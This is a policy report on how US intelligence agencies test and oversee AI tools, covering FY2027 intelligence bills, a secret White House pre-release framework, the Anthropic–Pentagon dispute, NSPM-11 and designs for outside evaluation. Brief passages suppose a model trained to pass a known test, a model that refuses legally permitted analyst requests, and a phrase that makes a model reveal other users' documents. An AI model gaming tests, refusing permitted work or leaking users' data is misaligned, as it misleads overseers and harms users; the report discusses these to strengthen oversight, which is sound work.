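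One provision of the bill, outside its AI title, could help an employee who knew that an agency had hidden bad test results. Employees currently have to get the Director's instructions on how to contact the committees securely before taking an urgent complaint directly to them. The bill would let employees go ahead if no instructions came within seven days.

The bill would also abolish the post of intelligence community chief data officer. ICD 505 gives that officer the job of setting minimum standards for documenting training data, so ODNI would have to reassign that job.

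The House committee passed its own version on July 20. The bill would give the intelligence community's inspector general new authorities, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It would also write into law the post of community-wide chief AI officer, which ICD 505 already requires. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) reports that the bill combines this oversight with more investment in AI.

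As of December 8, 2026, neither version was law. The House Rules Committee's text of the annual defence bill with that date, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes an intelligence authorization act as one of its nine divisions. The Senate's AI provisions will take effect only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

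Even then, part of the law will be secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion, but puts the committee's detailed budget recommendations in a classified annex, whose spending schedule has the same legal status as the published text. Readers of the public bill therefore can't tell how much Congress is spending on AI for China analysts, or how much of that pays for testing.

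### The White House's unpublished testing framework

The White House has a separate framework under which companies can submit advanced models for government review before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the White House said the framework met its August 1, 2026 deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

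In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

The government's reviews could help an intelligence agency choose a model, since testers might find a dangerous flaw before any analyst used it. But the reviews wouldn't show whether the agency's finished tool can summarise Chinese purchasing notices.

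NSA's role also creates a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so a flaw in a widely used AI model could be valuable to it for spying. The government uses an existing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a company about a security flaw or keep it secret. The Senate bill would require NSA's director to report to Congress on whether this procedure can handle flaws in AI systems.

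Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the group narrowed its request after suing to four categories: the framework's text, the terms for companies joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse, the identity of the government's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both schemes.

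On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them in full. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

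### Secrecy and disclosure

Testers have good reasons to keep parts of their programme secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass the test. A foreign intelligence service that knew which attacks testers had tried could concentrate on others. Companies may also refuse to hand over unreleased models if the government might publish their trade secrets, which is a serious problem for a voluntary programme.

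The same reasons apply to an intelligence agency's own tests. If the agency disclosed that its tool fails on blurry scans, the Chinese military could post more of them. Publishing a test based on intercepted messages could also reveal whose messages NSA can read.

The argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the tests are any good or whether the government treats companies equally. Allen argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The government calls the framework voluntary, so Allen may overstate the framework's power. But outsiders can't judge how voluntary it is without seeing the terms and knowing what happens to a company that declines.

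The arguments for secrecy are strongest for test questions, attack methods and intelligence sources, and much weaker for the legal authority behind the programme and the general terms on which companies take part. A seven-page framework probably contains few test questions, and the government could black out any it does contain. A judge can read withheld records privately to decide whether the government has withheld too much, though judges often defer to officials on what is classified.

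### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier's main power over a government customer is to refuse to sell or to set conditions on the sale. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Nguyen.

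The dispute went to court, and in June 2026 an introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's essays described it as a legal battle. Later rulings may have affected the designation. But a win for Anthropic wouldn't require intelligence agencies to buy its models, and NSPM-11 would still direct agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

The Department of War's decisions about suppliers affect the NSA and NGA more directly than the CIA, which already plans to buy from several companies. Any agency that stops using a model has to test the replacement from the beginning.

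It may also end up with a worse tool. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right than any other model on AA-Omniscience, though it also guessed often. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

NSPM-11 also responds to the related fear that a supplier might switch off a model the government already depends on. As Nguyen describes it, the rule requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company breaks the rule, the government can end its contract.

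This rule helps reliability because an agency's test results are useful only while the model stays the same. It is easiest to enforce when the agency runs its own copy of the model. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the agency has to rely on the supplier's word and repeat its own tests.

The rule could also delay urgent repairs. Suppose a supplier finds that a certain phrase makes its model reveal other users' documents. The supplier would need approval before fixing the copy that analysts use, so the agency should decide in advance who can approve a security fix at night or on a holiday.

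The rule applies to changes to a system already in use, so it may not cover a limit that was there from the start. If a developer trained a model to refuse certain requests about surveillance, the model could refuse them from its first day at an agency, with no later change. Testers should therefore include requests that analysts are legally allowed to make but that a commercial model might refuse.

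### Who should set the limits

The case for letting the government decide is that it answers to voters and courts, while a company answers mainly to its owners. Officials also have classified information that suppliers lack. If suppliers could forbid lawful missions, executives at a few companies would be making national security policy, and an agency might discover in an emergency that it couldn't use its own tools.

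The case for letting companies set limits is that a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and that the law may be out of date. Reading the public posts and purchased location data of millions of Americans used to take more staff than any agency had, so Congress had less reason to restrict it. The executive branch's own lawyers also often decide what counts as "lawful", sometimes in secret.

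Some of this disagreement is about facts that a test could settle. If a company thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets, the agency can measure the model's error rate and show the result to an independent evaluator. Testing can't resolve disagreement about how much surveillance of its own citizens a country should allow.

Nguyen, NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should decide that question. He wants lawmakers to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into the defence and intelligence bills, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, its assurance and accountability rules, and the revised policy on autonomous weapons. He also wants them to fund staff, computing and independent evaluation. A statute would last longer than a memorandum, which the next president can cancel. But a law against "unlawful" surveillance would add little unless Congress also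 defined which uses of AI are unlawful.

Nguyen describes NSPM-11 as the policy of a government that can't build the most advanced AI itself and so uses contracts to gain some control over the companies that can. He says the national security agencies are building their own means of verification, with standard testing methods and a dedicated test range. Such testing would be independent of the suppliers, but not of the agencies that want to use the tools, unless Congress or an inspector general also had access to the results.

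Horowitz is more concerned about whether officials will follow the rules. He supports the memorandum's insistence that people stay responsible for what AI does, which he says experts from both parties have advocated for years. But he thinks this works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he says the White House has acted for 18 months as if executive power had no limits. He therefore wants Congress to closely oversee AI through the annual defence bill.

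The privacy group EPIC objects to the rules themselves. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the framework issued with the previous memorandum, NSM-25, banned certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and listed minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum, NSPM-11, contains no such framework. EPIC also notes that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A tool that searches messages between China and the United States could easily pick up those of noncitizens, such as Chinese students at American universities.

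EPIC was writing four days after Trump signed the memorandum. The governance policy that the memorandum ordered doesn't appear to be public yet, but it could restore some of the missing detail.

### What a credible outside check would need

Outside evaluators would need security clearances and access to the whole tool, including the classified documents it reads, not just the commercial model inside it.

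Outside evaluators would also have to choose the cases themselves. Suppose a tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, 1,000 of them about China's missile force. If it gets 20% of the missile summaries and 1% of the others wrong, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If the agency withheld the missile summaries as too sensitive, the evaluators would find an error rate of 1%, which would be accurate for the summaries they saw but would leave out most of the tool's errors.

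An inspector general could run such a check with outside AI specialists and linguists. The inspector general already has legal access to the records, and the specialists would know how to test a model. The agency shouldn't be able to end the specialists' contract because it disliked the result, and the intelligence committees should receive the findings at the same time as the agency's head.

The report should give error rates for each use, along with the number of cases, the error limit the agency set before the test, and the share of errors that human reviewers caught. It should also list the attacks the evaluators tried. If the agency reported only that a system had passed, Congress would have to trust that the agency had chosen an appropriate limit.

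Most of that detail should stay classified, but a short public version is possible for many tools. For example, the agency could report that evaluators checked 3,000 machine summaries of foreign-language public documents, that between 2% and 4% contained an error that changed the meaning, and that its limit was 5%. This wouldn't identify a source, a Chinese target or the kind of document the tool handles poorly. Officials have already said publicly that they use AI to translate and summarise foreign material, so mentioning that use would reveal nothing new.

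The agency would still have to consider what an adversary could learn by combining several reports. If it published one error rate for all languages and another for all languages except Chinese, along with the number of cases in each, China could calculate the error rate for Chinese. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing a single figure for several tools, or by waiting to publish until it has replaced the version that evaluators tested.

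For a tool that warns of an attack on Taiwan, even the number of test cases might reveal too much. The public statement might then include only who tested the tool, when, and whether it met its limit. The evaluators should write and sign that statement themselves, and should have to withdraw it if the agency changes the model without another test.
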